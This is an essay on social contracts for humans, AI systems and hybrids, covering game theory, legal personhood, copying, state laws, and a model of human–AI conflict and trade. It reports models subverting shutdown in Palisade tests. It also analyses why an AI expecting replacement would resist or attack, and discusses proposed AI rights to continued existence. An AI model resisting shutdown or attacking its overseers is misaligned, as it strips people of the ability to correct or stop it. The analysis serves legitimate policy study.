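# Social contracts for humans, AI systems and hybrids: enforcement, stability and the protection of human rights

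## What the contract has to achieve

A social contract is a set of rules that the members of a society keep because each expects the others to keep and enforce them. The members don't need to have signed anything. The rule against pushing into a queue, for example, is a small part of a social contract. Philosophers have written about social contracts since the seventeenth century, nearly always with humans in mind. Over the past two decades, a few AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers have asked what such a contract would look like if some of the members were machines.

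Omohundro (2009), in *Creating a Cooperative Future*, a talk to an AI group in the San Francisco Bay Area, turned the question into something close to a specification. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher with a doctorate in physics, began from three assumptions. More intelligent and more powerful entities are coming. They will live in a mixed population of humans, AIs and hybrids, where a hybrid is an actor whose decisions come from people and AI systems together, such as a person with AI delegates or a neural implant. And designers will have built some of these entities to cooperate, but not all of them. For that world Omohundro wanted social contracts that meet three requirements:

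1. The participants themselves enforce them.
2. They are stable against malicious entities, accidental runaway, collusion and deception.
3. They preserve cooperative human values, for example human rights and property rights.

The first requirement follows from the assumption about power. Ordinary law leans on a state that is stronger than any citizen. If some members of the society are stronger than the state, no outside force can compel them, and the compelling has to come from the other members. In the abstract of another talk that year Omohundro wrote that cooperative contracts "need to be self-stabilizing and self-enforcing". A rule is self-enforcing if each party does best to keep it, given what the others do. (A party is an agent whom the contract binds and who can invoke it against others.)

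The four dangers in the second requirement are distinct. A malicious entity wants to cause harm or does not mind causing it. Runaway is unintended growth or escalation that outpaces the response to it. Collusion is coordination among some parties that benefits them by breaking rules that protect the rest, or by making those rules ineffective. Deception is giving another party a false belief about one's acts, goals or identity for gain. Omohundro based his model on biology. The cells of a body cooperate, cancer arises when some of them stop, and the immune system responds to it, much as police and courts respond to criminals in a human society.

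Meeting the first two requirements does not ensure the third. In a 2008 talk on morality, Omohundro compared the task to the founding of the United States, where the Bill of Rights identified what the country wanted to protect and the Constitution provided mechanisms, such as the separation of powers, to protect it. Somebody has to choose the rights before anyone can judge whether the mechanisms preserve them.

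The present social contract may need to change to cover AI systems and hybrids. *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* argues that existing laws, morals and conventions are based on the assumptions that all humans have roughly the same intelligence, live for a limited time and share a set of motives. Machines more intelligent than people would immediately break the first assumption, and probably the other two.

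### Which side of the road

Omohundro's example of a social contract is the rule about which side of the road to drive on. Suppose that passing an oncoming car safely is worth 1 to a driver and a collision is worth 0. If everybody else keeps right, a driver earns 1 by keeping right and 0 by keeping left, so drivers have reason to follow the rule even without police enforcement. The same is true of keeping left if everybody else keeps left.

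The rule also recovers from small disturbances. If 80 percent of drivers keep left, a driver who keeps left passes safely 80 times in 100 and one who keeps right only 20 times, so the 20 percent who keep right are safer switching back. The rest benefit from keeping right only once more than half of all drivers do. That threshold is a rough measure of how much coordination it takes to overturn the rule.

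Sweden did overturn its convention of driving on the left, in 1967. Until then Swedes had kept to the left even though all the neighbouring countries drove on the right and more than 90 percent of Swedish drivers had the steering wheel on the left, which gave them a poor view when overtaking. According to FIA's *Motormännens Riksförbund (M) celebrates 50 years of driving on the right*, the Swedish motorists' association argued that changing sides would make the roads safer. In a 1955 referendum about 83 percent of voters chose to stay on the left, but parliament approved the change in 1963, and a four-year education programme followed. At 4:50 a.m. on Sunday 3 September 1967, every vehicle on the road had to stop, cross carefully to the right-hand side and stop again before driving on at 5:00. Police recorded 157 minor accidents that day, 32 of them with injuries.

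According to Omohundro's slide, such a switch "requires collusion". "Coordination" is more accurate, since the drivers who switched took nothing from anyone. The example also shows that a self-enforcing rule can need outside help to become established. Sweden changed rules with the help of a parliament, a traffic ban and a very large number of new road signs, and only afterwards could the new rule enforce itself. A society with nobody strong enough to do what the Swedish parliament did would have found the change much harder.

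Driving is an easy case, because no ordinary driver gains by being the only one on the wrong side of the road. A driver who wants a crash does gain, so the rule doesn't deter him, which may be why Omohundro called it only "fairly" self-enforcing. Rules about property, promises and violence are harder to enforce, because even an ordinary party can gain by cheating while others comply.

### Justifying rules and explaining them

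Writers on the social contract have had two different aims. John Locke, Jean-Jacques Rousseau and John Rawls used consent to explain when authority is justified. For Locke, people with natural rights agree to a government that will protect those rights, and may resist one that does not. For Rousseau, citizens are free under the law because they make it together. Rawls appealed to a hypothetical agreement, the one people would reach if none of them knew what place in society they would occupy.

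Most current work on AI uses the social contract in this way, to judge whether an arrangement is justified. In *AI and the Social Contract*, Schiff assesses how governments and companies now govern AI against five contract theories and three kinds of consent (explicit, tacit and hypothetical), and finds it lacking in accountability, participation, rights protection, fairness and freedom from coercion. An arrangement could pass all these tests of legitimacy and still collapse the first time a strong party found it profitable to cheat.

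Thomas Hobbes, David Hume and the contemporary economist Ken Binmore are more useful on that problem because they ask why rules hold at all among self-interested agents. Hobbes thought that agreements bind only where a sovereign can punish those who break them, but Omohundro's first requirement does without such an outside power. Hume thought that conventions can arise without a sovereign or a promise, as when two men in a boat row together because neither gets anywhere alone. Binmore put Hume's idea in terms of game theory. He describes a social contract as one of the stable patterns of behaviour in a game that people play repeatedly, where those who enforce the rules are also players and are kept in check by other players.

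The first two of Omohundro's requirements belong to this explanatory tradition. They depend little on consent, and consent would matter less than usual with machines, since whoever designs an agent can design it to agree.

The third requirement brings back the question of justification, as an example from Hume shows. He imagined rational creatures living among humans but too weak to resist us or even make us feel their resentment. He thought compassion would oblige us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us and they could hold no property against us. In a contract between humans and much stronger AI systems, humans might be in the position of those creatures. A theory that only explains which rules hold among self-interested parties can account for that outcome but gives no grounds for calling it a failure. Those grounds have to come from the other tradition, which is about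 what people are owed whether or not they can enforce it.

### When cheating pays

Omohundro (2008) counts a system as an artificial intelligence if it has goals and tries to accomplish them by acting in the world, choosing the actions it believes most likely to succeed. This is close to game theory's definition of a player, so game theory can be applied to such systems. In a simple example, two parties, A and B, have a rule against seizing each other's resources, and each can keep the rule or break it. The numbers are each party's payoffs in one round.

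| | B keeps the rule | B breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the rule | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A breaks the rule | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. The driving game has two obvious ones, everybody left and everybody right. In this game, the only equilibrium is for both players to break the rule. If B keeps the rule, A gets 5 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks the rule, A gets 1 by breaking it and 0 by keeping it. A therefore does better by breaking it whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They end up with 1 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had kept the rule. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and talking beforehand does not solve it. B has no reason to believe A's promise to keep the rule, because A will still gain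 by breaking it. This is called a commitment problem.

Repetition can change the answer if the parties expect to keep meeting with no known end. Suppose each keeps the rule until the other breaks it, then breaks it in every later round. A party's choice then depends on its discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values a gain one round later compared with the same gain now. Keeping the rule for good is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). Breaking it today brings 5 at once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the rule is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more. For example, a party with δ = 0.9 keeps the rule because keeping it is worth 30 and breaking it 14, while a party with δ = 0.3 breaks it because keeping it is worth about 4.3 and breaking it about 5.4.

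The threshold rises with the reward for cheating. If that reward were 9 instead of 5, δ would have to reach 0.75. The chance of a next round also matters. A patient party with a discount factor of 0.95 that sees only an even chance of surviving to the next round behaves as if its δ were 0.475, and cheats. An AI system that expects its owners to replace it soon is in roughly that position, however patient its designers made it.

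Cooperation can also fail when the players know which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to keep the rule in that round, so nobody has a reason to keep it in the round before, and so on back to the first. Omohundro credits the game theorist Robert Aumann with showing that cooperation can still survive if the players have limited reasoning power, because one player can use up the other's processing with signals.

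The assumption that worries me-too optimists least and should worry them most is that the victim can still retaliate.

 

Suppose instead that a first successful attack leaves A in control, so that it collects 4 in every later round. Breaking the rule then beats keeping it at every value of δ, however patient A is. Omohundro argued that a weaker party might still hold out. An entity in conflict can make its own structure hard for others to sense, store and predict while keeping this easy for itself, because posing a hard problem is easier than solving one. (He assumes that P ≠ NP, the unproven conjecture that for some problems a computer can check an answer quickly but cannot find one quickly.) Both sides then use up resources on puzzles, a condition he called "Mutually Assured Distraction", and both would gain by making peace. The argument has some force between two machines that can redesign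 themselves. It is much weaker for humans, who cannot redesign their bodies in this way, and an attacker who only wants to destroy something does not need to solve its puzzles first.

Repeated play can also hold bad rules in place as firmly as good ones, so stability, though a good contract needs it, is not evidence that a contract is good. If a rule lowers every member's payoff by 1 per round and benefits nobody, but the other members reduce the payoff of anyone who breaks it by 2, everyone keeps the rule. Omohundro noted that some social contracts go against the preferences of every member.

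### Law or shared values

Most work on AI safety tries to give machines the right goals. The economist Robin Hanson argued that this was the wrong priority in *Prefer Law to Values*, published on the blog Overcoming Bias in October 2009. He thought his students and the experts at a workshop after that year's Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, had both missed the larger point. The students had told him they wanted future robots weak, short-lived and low in status. The experts were willing to accept powerful robots but mostly agreed that the robots must have the right values.

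Hanson asked his readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would look for a place where they could prosper and where they and their property would be safe. Few would choose a country because its inhabitants were weak, or study surveys of their values. Hanson argued that, while robots are not vastly more capable than people, people should likewise want them to be capable and law-abiding, because such robots make productive partners. Later, when people have few skills left to sell, the choice is more like picking a country to retire in, and it matters most whether the inhabitants respect a pensioner's property. If the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that they use with humans, even a modest human share of a very rich economy could buy a comfortable life.

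One of Hanson's readers objected that builders who can make a machine value obedience to the law can presumably give it other values too, so there is no need to choose between them. Another asked about robots that want to turn everything into paperclips, and added that any such law must prevent the centralisation of power, since elites have skewed markets and courts in their own favour for most of history. Hanson had already answered the paperclip objection in his post, where he argues that a robot can want anything as long as it has to trade for it. The objection about power is harder to answer. The good outcome he describes depends on humans and robots sharing one law, which protects the weak only if something stops the strong from splitting it into separate laws for each group. Slave-owning societies, for example, enforced contracts scrupulously among the owners while denying the slaves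 any property.

Values still play some part. An essay in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) describes the moral emotions as an internal mechanism for cooperation and political, legal and economic structures as an external one. Human societies have always relied on both, and no one knows how well the external mechanism works alone.

Others have since made the case for contracts in more detail. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for harm would move them and humans from a prisoner's dilemma to repeated trade. In *Against Coercion* (2026), Sekatskaya proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract" in which AI systems gain rights to continued existence and to property and help to police one another, though she concedes that it guarantees nothing.

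### A checklist for proposals

Omohundro's requirements, together with the questions of membership and change that his talk also raises, give a designer or a judge of any such proposal eight things to check:

1. Who is a party, and how does the contract count hybrids and copies?
2. Does each party do better by keeping the rules than by breaking them, given its discount factor and its chance of still being there in the next round?
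3. Which parties are the enforcers, who monitor others or impose a cost on those who break the rules, and what do they gain by doing it?
4. What limits the damage when a party is malicious, or when runaway outpaces the response?
5. How many parties would have to collude to break or empty the rules, and what keeps them from doing so?
6. Can a party profit from deception about its acts, goals or identity before the others find out?
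7. Do human rights and property rights hold when humans are the weaker side?
8. Can the parties change a bad rule without giving the strongest of them a way to remove the good ones?

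## Deciding who is a party: people, AI systems, hybrids and copies

A society's rules can protect an entity, so that harming it counts as a breach. They can bind it, so that it faces a penalty for breaking them. They can also let it trigger enforcement against others by suing, complaining or voting. Some entities have only some of these standings, so membership is not a single yes-or-no question, although it looks like one because most human adults have all three.

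| | Do the rules protect it? | Do they bind it? | Can it invoke them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human adult | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Infant | Yes | No | Only through a guardian |
| Corporation | Its property and contracts | Yes | Yes, but it has no vote |
| Ship in maritime law | No | Yes | No |
| Whanganui River | Yes | No | Only through guardians |
| Present AI system | No | No | No |

A baby can own a house and has a right not to be hurt, but nobody sues it for breaking a vase. A corporation signs contracts, pays damages and goes to court in its own name. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a ship and a river. A maritime court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim, because the owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, recognising it as an ancestor of the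 local Māori people, without claiming that it is conscious.

Current AI systems have none of the three standings. Developers train them to follow rules and operators can switch them off, but no court can make an AI system pay damages, since it owns nothing. The law treats it as a tool, so claims for damages are made against the person who used it or the firm that made it.

An infant has protection but is not a party to the contract, because the rules do not bind it. Some combinations of rights and obligations are dangerous. An entity that can sue but has no assets can harass others at no risk to itself. An entity that the rules bind but do not protect is in the position of a slave. Leibo and colleagues note that legal systems treated escaped slaves as quasi-persons to hold them responsible for their actions.

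### Three kinds of hybrid

A woman who lets an AI agent trade, book and negotiate for her still has one vote, and she owns what the agent earns. If the agent breaks a contract, she ordinarily pays, as the driver of a car does, unless a defect makes the manufacturer responsible. But she may argue that she neither controlled nor foresaw the agent's decision, and if a court accepts that, the victim gets nothing. KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) describes a Missouri bill that would close this gap by making the owner or user responsible for any harm.

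As a compromise, Roman law let a slave do business with a fund, the *peculium*, which capped the owner's liability. Leibo and colleagues suggest a digital version, with registered capital or insurance behind each agent. But if the woman's agent has 100,000 behind it and does 400,000 of damage, the victim bears the other 300,000. The cap also gives her less reason to keep the agent from taking risks.

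A person who asks an AI agent how to vote still has only one vote. But if three million people consult the same assistant, its developer may influence three million votes without holding any of them, and counting voters correctly doesn't prevent this.

A firm that people and AI systems run together can already be a legal person. Delaware, home to 68 percent of the Fortune 500 companies in 2022, is considering an extreme version called the Artificial Intelligence Company. *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a review by the law firm Fasken, describes the draft. An AI agent manages the company, which needs no directors, executives or employees, and the company owns property, signs contracts and litigates in its own name. Its one member, a person or another company, supplies the capital and is liable only if they fail to keep the company adequately capitalised or use it for fraud or a wilful breach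 of law. Nobody gains a vote under this arrangement, and in most cases only the company's own capital pays for a breach.

Delaware's secretary of state and the head of the legal software company Norm AI, who back the state's proposal for AI-run companies, argue in Fortune (2026) that a legal identity creates a defined entity that can be held responsible and made to pay damages. Critics think it shields the owner from liability. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, worried about "outsourcing liability", according to WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*.

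Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank describes a mechanism that supports the critics, in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Because AI entities cost almost nothing to create, an owner can split one business among many of them, each with little capital. Suppose the law requires each company to hold 100,000 in capital. If an owner puts 10 million into one company, that company can pay in full for a harm of 5 million. If the owner splits the same money equally among 100 companies and one of them causes that harm, the victim collects 100,000 and bears 98 percent of the loss, even though every company met the requirement. Many such entities may also run on the same model and fail together, which makes the risk harder to pool.

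A person with a neural implant seems the simplest hybrid, because one body means one voter and one property owner. Treating him as a single party is right as long as the implant only helps him do what he wants, but it becomes doubtful if somebody else can change what he wants. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, expect neurological technologies that allow fairly fine-grained control of human motivation, and they suggest stricter standards of consent and limits on some kinds of modification. A sensible rule would hold the wearer responsible for his own acts and the supplier responsible for defects and any outside control. The wearer would keep his vote, but he would also need a right to refuse updates, because a supplier might otherwise be able to change the votes of a million customers overnight. The rule would also need to settle who owns the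 software, since a supplier that keeps title to it and can switch it off has power over the person who depends on it.

### Why copies break head-counting

Suppose that a country has 10 million human voters and gives the vote to one AI system. One extra vote changes very little, but the system then makes 10 million copies of itself, each with the same claim to a vote as the original. Together, the original and its copies outnumber the human voters by one. Far fewer copies could decide a normal election. If the humans split 5.1 million to 4.9 million, the AI and 200,000 copies can reverse the result by voting for the losing side.

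Giving each person one vote works among humans because new voters take about 18 years to raise and may disagree with their parents. An AI system can copy itself as fast as it can get hardware, and the copies can start out with identical goals. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either modify one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

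Anything else that a society shares out per head has the same problem. A fund of 10 billion pays 1,000 to each of 10 million people, but only 500 each once 10 million copies also qualify. Copying also weakens punishment, because an AI system under sanction might clone itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of a failed firm start a "phoenix company" to escape its debts. And if the copies are willing to sacrifice themselves for a common goal, threatening one of them achieves little. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that sanctions might have to target the group's goals or whoever created the group.

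Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. They add that equal moral status does not require equal treatment in every respect. A state might limit the political power of copies that result from illegal mass replication, to remove the incentive for making them. The rules could still protect such a copy from cruelty as fully as they protect a human voter, without giving it any say in what the rules are.

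### Counting by origin, owner, stake or personhood

One program can pose as a thousand parties by opening a thousand accounts, without making any copies of itself. In computer security this is called a Sybil attack. In the standard paper on the subject, John Douceur showed in 2002 that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. Participants who enforce a contract themselves can therefore share the work of enforcement, but they still need a trusted way to establish how many of them there are.

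*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a digital credential that proves its holder is a human being. It has two essential properties. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and the holder appears under a different pseudonym at each service, so the services and the issuer cannot link the holder's activities even if they pool their records. An online forum could allow one verified account per credential and keep out a person it had banned without learning that person's name.

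The scheme relies on AI systems being unable to pass as people in the physical world or break modern cryptography. A state might, for example, issue a credential to everybody who has a tax number, and the 10 million copies would get none. Adler and colleagues favour several issuers so that none holds too much power, but a person might then collect a credential from each. That is tolerable on a forum, but in an election the issuers would have to make sure that each voter used only one.

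The alternatives are to count by origin, by owner or by stake.

| What the contract counts | Votes for the AI and its 10 million copies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Origin, with one vote for each family of copies | 1 | A slightly altered copy can pass as a new system |
| Owner, whose AI systems add nothing to his own vote | 0 | Some systems have no owner that anyone can find |
| Stake, with votes in proportion to a deposit | Depends on the deposit, however many copies there are | The rich gain control |
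| Proof of personhood | 0 | People can sell or lend their credentials |

Counting by origin requires a record of descent. Leibo and colleagues describe systems in which each new agent permanently carries its creator's address and might inherit its family's reputation or start on probation. It is hard to decide when two copies have become different enough to count separately. Copies may agree on very little after ten years of different work, but if the law treats them as separate parties too readily, an owner can gain votes by making trivial changes.

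Under stake-based voting, an AI system gains no votes by copying itself. If 10 million people deposit 100 each, an AI system that deposits 1,000 has about a millionth of the votes, whether it acts as one agent or as 10 million. But an AI system that deposits 1 billion has half the votes without making any copies, so a contract meant to protect humans when they are the poorer side cannot count votes by stake.

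Proof of personhood restricts voting to humans, but it can fail if people let AI systems use their credentials. Leibo and colleagues warn of a market in which poor people sell their identities to AI systems. They suggest making the credentials impossible to transfer, which would prevent outright sales but would hardly stop someone from taking money to use his own credential on an AI system's behalf.

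A contract can count parties differently for different purposes. Proof of personhood is the best of the four methods for allocating votes. Deposits are useful for paying damages, and shared origin helps with tracking reputation and preventing a clone from escaping a penalty.

### How much legal personality to grant

A legal person is an entity that can have rights and duties in law. Legislators could deny AI systems this status, give them some rights and duties, or grant them full legal personhood.

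| | No legal personality | Selected rights and duties | Full standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for harm | Owner, user or developer | The AI system from a registered fund, and its owner if there is one | The AI system |
| What it owns | Nothing | What the law specifies, such as the fund | Its own property, including its weights and computing power |
| Who can stop it | Owner or state | A registrar or court can withdraw its right to operate | The state, after due process |
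| Can it vote? | No | Not unless the law says so | Still to be settled |

The argument for granting AI systems no rights is that a human always remains answerable. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) want natural persons to control every AI system, each system to be registered, and its decisions to be readable by a court, so that no owner can escape responsibility by blaming a machine. They expect almost any grant of rights to lead to further grants, until humans have lost power.

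Leibo and colleagues object that some systems will have no human owner. An agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers could outlive its owner and then do harm. One answer is to shut down any system without an owner. This works if the authorities can find the hardware and nothing important depends on the system. It is much less attractive if the agent manages payments or runs part of a supply chain.

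They propose selecting the rights and duties that each kind of system needs, an approach they call "sanctionability without suffrage". An AI system would have to register before it could do business. The registrar would check who operates or supervises it and what code it runs, and might require a deposit. If the system caused harm, a court could seize the deposit and revoke the registration. Other agents would then have to refuse to deal with it or face penalties themselves, much as medieval courts withdrew the law's protection from an outlaw. One version penalizes only the offender, while another also imposes some penalty on its supervisors and peers to give them a reason to watch it.

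The registration scheme depends on the companies that supply the underlying models to check credentials and turn away outlaws. Leibo and colleagues assume that those companies are already under proper control. A system running on a freely available model could avoid the checks.

Full standing goes much further. Sekatskaya would make deleting a digital agent a crime and give each agent inalienable ownership of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and of the computing power it needs to exist. She leaves open how to tell one agent from another when agents can be copied. Full standing is unworkable without some limit on copying, because if every copy counts as an agent, a system that makes 10 million copies also creates 10 million permanent claims on computing power.

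Giving AI systems a right to continued existence may be less of an obstacle to safety than it sounds. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, examine how US law would treat an AI system if it were a natural person with that right. They find that the usual balancing of rights would still allow the government to suspend a dangerous system, provided that it stored the system's weights and state and reviewed the case. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. Suspension requires that someone still has the power to carry it out.

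### Suleyman's objection

Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, argued against rights for AI systems in Mint in September 2026. Societies extended rights to more people and to animals, he says, because they recognised a shared conscious experience, and legal tests of motive, intention and judgement are also tests of an inner life. An AI system can talk as if it had an inner life without having one. He criticises the AI company Anthropic for encouraging its model Claude to act like a conscientious objector when it disagrees with an instruction, because a system trained this way may one day argue for its own rights.

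Suleyman also argues that giving rights to a technology far more intelligent than people would create a rival that competes for computing resources and demands more autonomy. He cites tests by Palisade Research in which some models subverted a shutdown mechanism up to 97 percent of the time, even when explicitly instructed not to. He also quotes the philosopher Will MacAskill's prediction that the collective interests of AI systems whose welfare matters morally would outweigh those of all humans a few years after the first such systems appear. Suleyman would build AI systems that lack sentience and remain subordinate to people.

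An AI system could have some kinds of standing without being conscious. Corporations and ships have no inner life, but the law binds both because doing so is useful. Alexander and Simon point out that many reasons for giving AI systems rights and duties concern human safety and the coherence of the law, and don't depend on the systems' welfare. This is an advantage because nobody can settle soon whether AI systems are conscious. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 25 to 30 percent for the chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade.

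This reply does not answer the argument about power. A company can become too powerful without having feelings, and so can an AI system with a bank account. To pay for harm, an AI system must hold something that a court can take, and what it holds may grow. A drafter who wants only accountability can keep the deposit in escrow, where the system can lose it but cannot spend it. That would not satisfy Salib and Goldstein, who want AI systems to own property and trade so that they have something to lose from a conflict with humans. MacAskill's point about numbers counts most against giving AI systems votes and welfare rights, and counts little against making them pay damages, because a duty to pay damages gives weight only to the victim's interests.

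### What the law says now

In the United States, most of the new legislation denies AI systems legal personality. Idaho passed the first such law in 2022. The statute, reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to artificial intelligence, "environmental elements", nonhuman animals and inanimate objects, but does not change the status of existing corporations. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee's legislature passed its bill in April 2026, by 26 votes to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House, according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). The bill excludes AI from the legal definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person".

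Legislators in twelve states have introduced bills of this kind since 2022, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a report on them. Much of the wording is nearly identical from state to state. The Regulatory Review reports that none of the laws and bills it lists in nine states has a sunset clause, so the laws will stay in force unless a legislature repeals them or a court strikes them down. The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's law as a breach of the separation of powers, and the case is pending.

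Liability is a common motive for banning AI personhood. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, wants to stop companies from blaming an AI system for harm such as a self-driving car crash, according to *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026), which Public Radio Tulsa republished from Oklahoma Voice. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counters that the law can already hold several parties responsible for one harm, and that a ban does not determine how to divide liability among them.

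Delaware is cautiously moving the other way. Its legislature could take up the company bill in January 2027. The bill would allow AI-run companies only in a 30-month trial and would keep them out of banking. The companies would have to tell the people they deal with that they are run by AI, and regulators could suspend them or ask a court to dissolve them, according to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents*. But a Delaware law of April 2026 bars AI agents from holding a physician assistant's licence or using the title of doctor (Delaware General Assembly, 2026). Albania says it has appointed an AI agent as its minister for public procurement, which gives the agent a public office without making it a legal person.

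The bans and the Delaware bill address slightly different things. Idaho's statute prevents an AI system from being a legal person, but it does not clearly prevent one from running a company that is already a legal person. An Idaho court might therefore have to decide how to treat a Delaware company with no human managers. Missouri's bill would address this problem by also forbidding AI systems to serve as managers or directors.

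## Testing whether peace pays for humans and AI systems

Because AI systems are legally property, an owner may copy, retrain or delete one at will. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein analyse how this affects the incentives of an AI system that is roughly as capable as a person and whose goals differ somewhat from its owner's. They use payoffs to argue for giving AI systems trading rights, so readers can check how much the argument depends on the numbers.

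### Conflict under present law

A company wants to get as much value as possible from its AI system. If the system shares 40 percent of its owner's goals and a replacement would share 80 percent, the company does better to switch. A system that can plan will foresee this and has reason to resist, since it can achieve nothing once it is shut down. It must also expect the police, the courts and perhaps the army to side with its owner.

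Salib and Goldstein treat conflict between humans and AIs as a two-player game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. Humans attack by shutting AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them. An AI attack is anything that stops humans from pursuing their own goals. Each attacker tries to disable the other side permanently, because an opponent that recovers can strike back.

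| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs get 5,000, humans get 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs get 0, humans get 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the only equilibrium is mutual attack, which leaves a total of 2,000 instead of 6,000. The payoffs rest on the assumptions that the winner takes the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of them, and that it is better to strike than to defend. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit the situation, including some in which each side would prefer to keep the peace if the other did. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

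Threats of punishment do not help here, because an AI system that already expects its owner to delete it has nothing more to lose from a fine.

### Why a right not to be harmed is fragile

One remedy is to forbid humans from deleting AI systems or changing their goals without consent. Salib and Goldstein model such a right by assuming that humans can still exploit AI systems but must treat them somewhat better. An AI system that obeys now gets a payoff of 1,500 and humans get 3,500, while a rebellion against exploitation still leaves each side with 1,000. The AI system therefore obeys, and humans keep exploiting it because they would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone.

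Under this peace, humans are safe only as long as they exploit the AI systems. If humans left the AI systems alone, an AI system would get 3,000 for restraint and 5,000 for attack, so it would attack.

Peace also depends on the size of the prize. In effect, the right moves 1,500 of the 5,000 from humans to AIs. The transfer must be more than 1,000, or the AIs would rather fight. It must also leave humans more than 3,000, or they would rather leave the AIs alone, which invites an attack. Both conditions can hold only if the prize is above 4,000. Salib and Goldstein show that with a prize of 3,999 the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no transfer can solve it.

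Even a transfer of the correct size would face a commitment problem. Humans lose whatever the AIs gain from the right, so the AIs have reason to doubt that humans will respect it when that loss becomes large. If the AIs expect humans to revoke the right one day, they are back in the first game.

### Many small trades

Salib and Goldstein think no court could enforce a simple pact between humans and AIs not to attack each other. If the AIs broke the pact and won, there would be no courts left and perhaps no humans left to bring a case. If humans broke it and won, the AIs with a claim against them would be gone.

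However, a court can enforce an ordinary sale. Suppose an AI system could design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. Without an enforceable contract, whoever receives the vaccine design or the computing time first does best by giving nothing in return. The cheat would get 5 and the victim 0, so neither side trades and each gets 1. With a contract, the victim can sue, so cheating brings only 2. Both sides then do better by keeping the bargain, which gives them 3 each.

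Each side can gain 5,000 by attacking but only 3 from a single trade. An attack ends the game, however, and with it any chance of further trade. After 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides would then keep the peace out of self-interest.

The courts in this scheme enforce the trades but not the peace. An AI system strong enough to overthrow the courts has no reason to fear their judgments. It keeps the peace because it would otherwise lose all future trades. The peace is therefore self-enforcing, and its strength is limited by the value of those trades.

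For contracts to work, an AI system also needs property rights and the right to sue for harm. Without property rights, its owner could confiscate whatever it earned, and if it couldn't sue for harm, a customer could threaten to destroy it unless it sold him its work. Corporations already have all three of these private-law rights.

Salib and Goldstein cite some evidence that trade makes peace more likely among humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other see less violence between them today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. In a 1999 review of research on trade and war, about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. The trial is the best evidence of cause and effect, but it measured votes, not violence. All three also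 concern trade between humans, where neither side could copy itself or expected soon to do all of the other's work more cheaply.

### How patient the parties must be

The figure of 1,667 rounds counts a trade in the distant future as fully as one today. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting would generally just raise the number of rounds required. That is true only of very patient parties, as some further arithmetic shows. (The calculations from here on extend their model and are not in their article, except where the text credits them.)

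With a discount factor of δ per round, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds the 5,000 from attacking only if δ is above 0.9994. If δ is 0.9995, trade overtakes attack after 3,583 rounds, compared with 1,667 without discounting. If δ is 0.999, all future trades together are worth only 3,000, so trade never overtakes attack.

An attack may also fail. If a failed attacker gets nothing, attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 5,000 times the chance of success.

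| Discount factor per round | Value of trading for ever | Attack pays if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 30,000 | Never pays |
| 0.9995 | 6,000 | Never pays |
| 0.999 | 3,000 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 300 | 6% |

The length of a round determines how demanding this is. If the parties trade every day, a δ of 0.9994 allows them to discount the future by about 20 percent a year, a rate many businesses could accept. If they trade once a year, they can discount it by only 0.06 percent a year, and hardly any government or firm is that patient.

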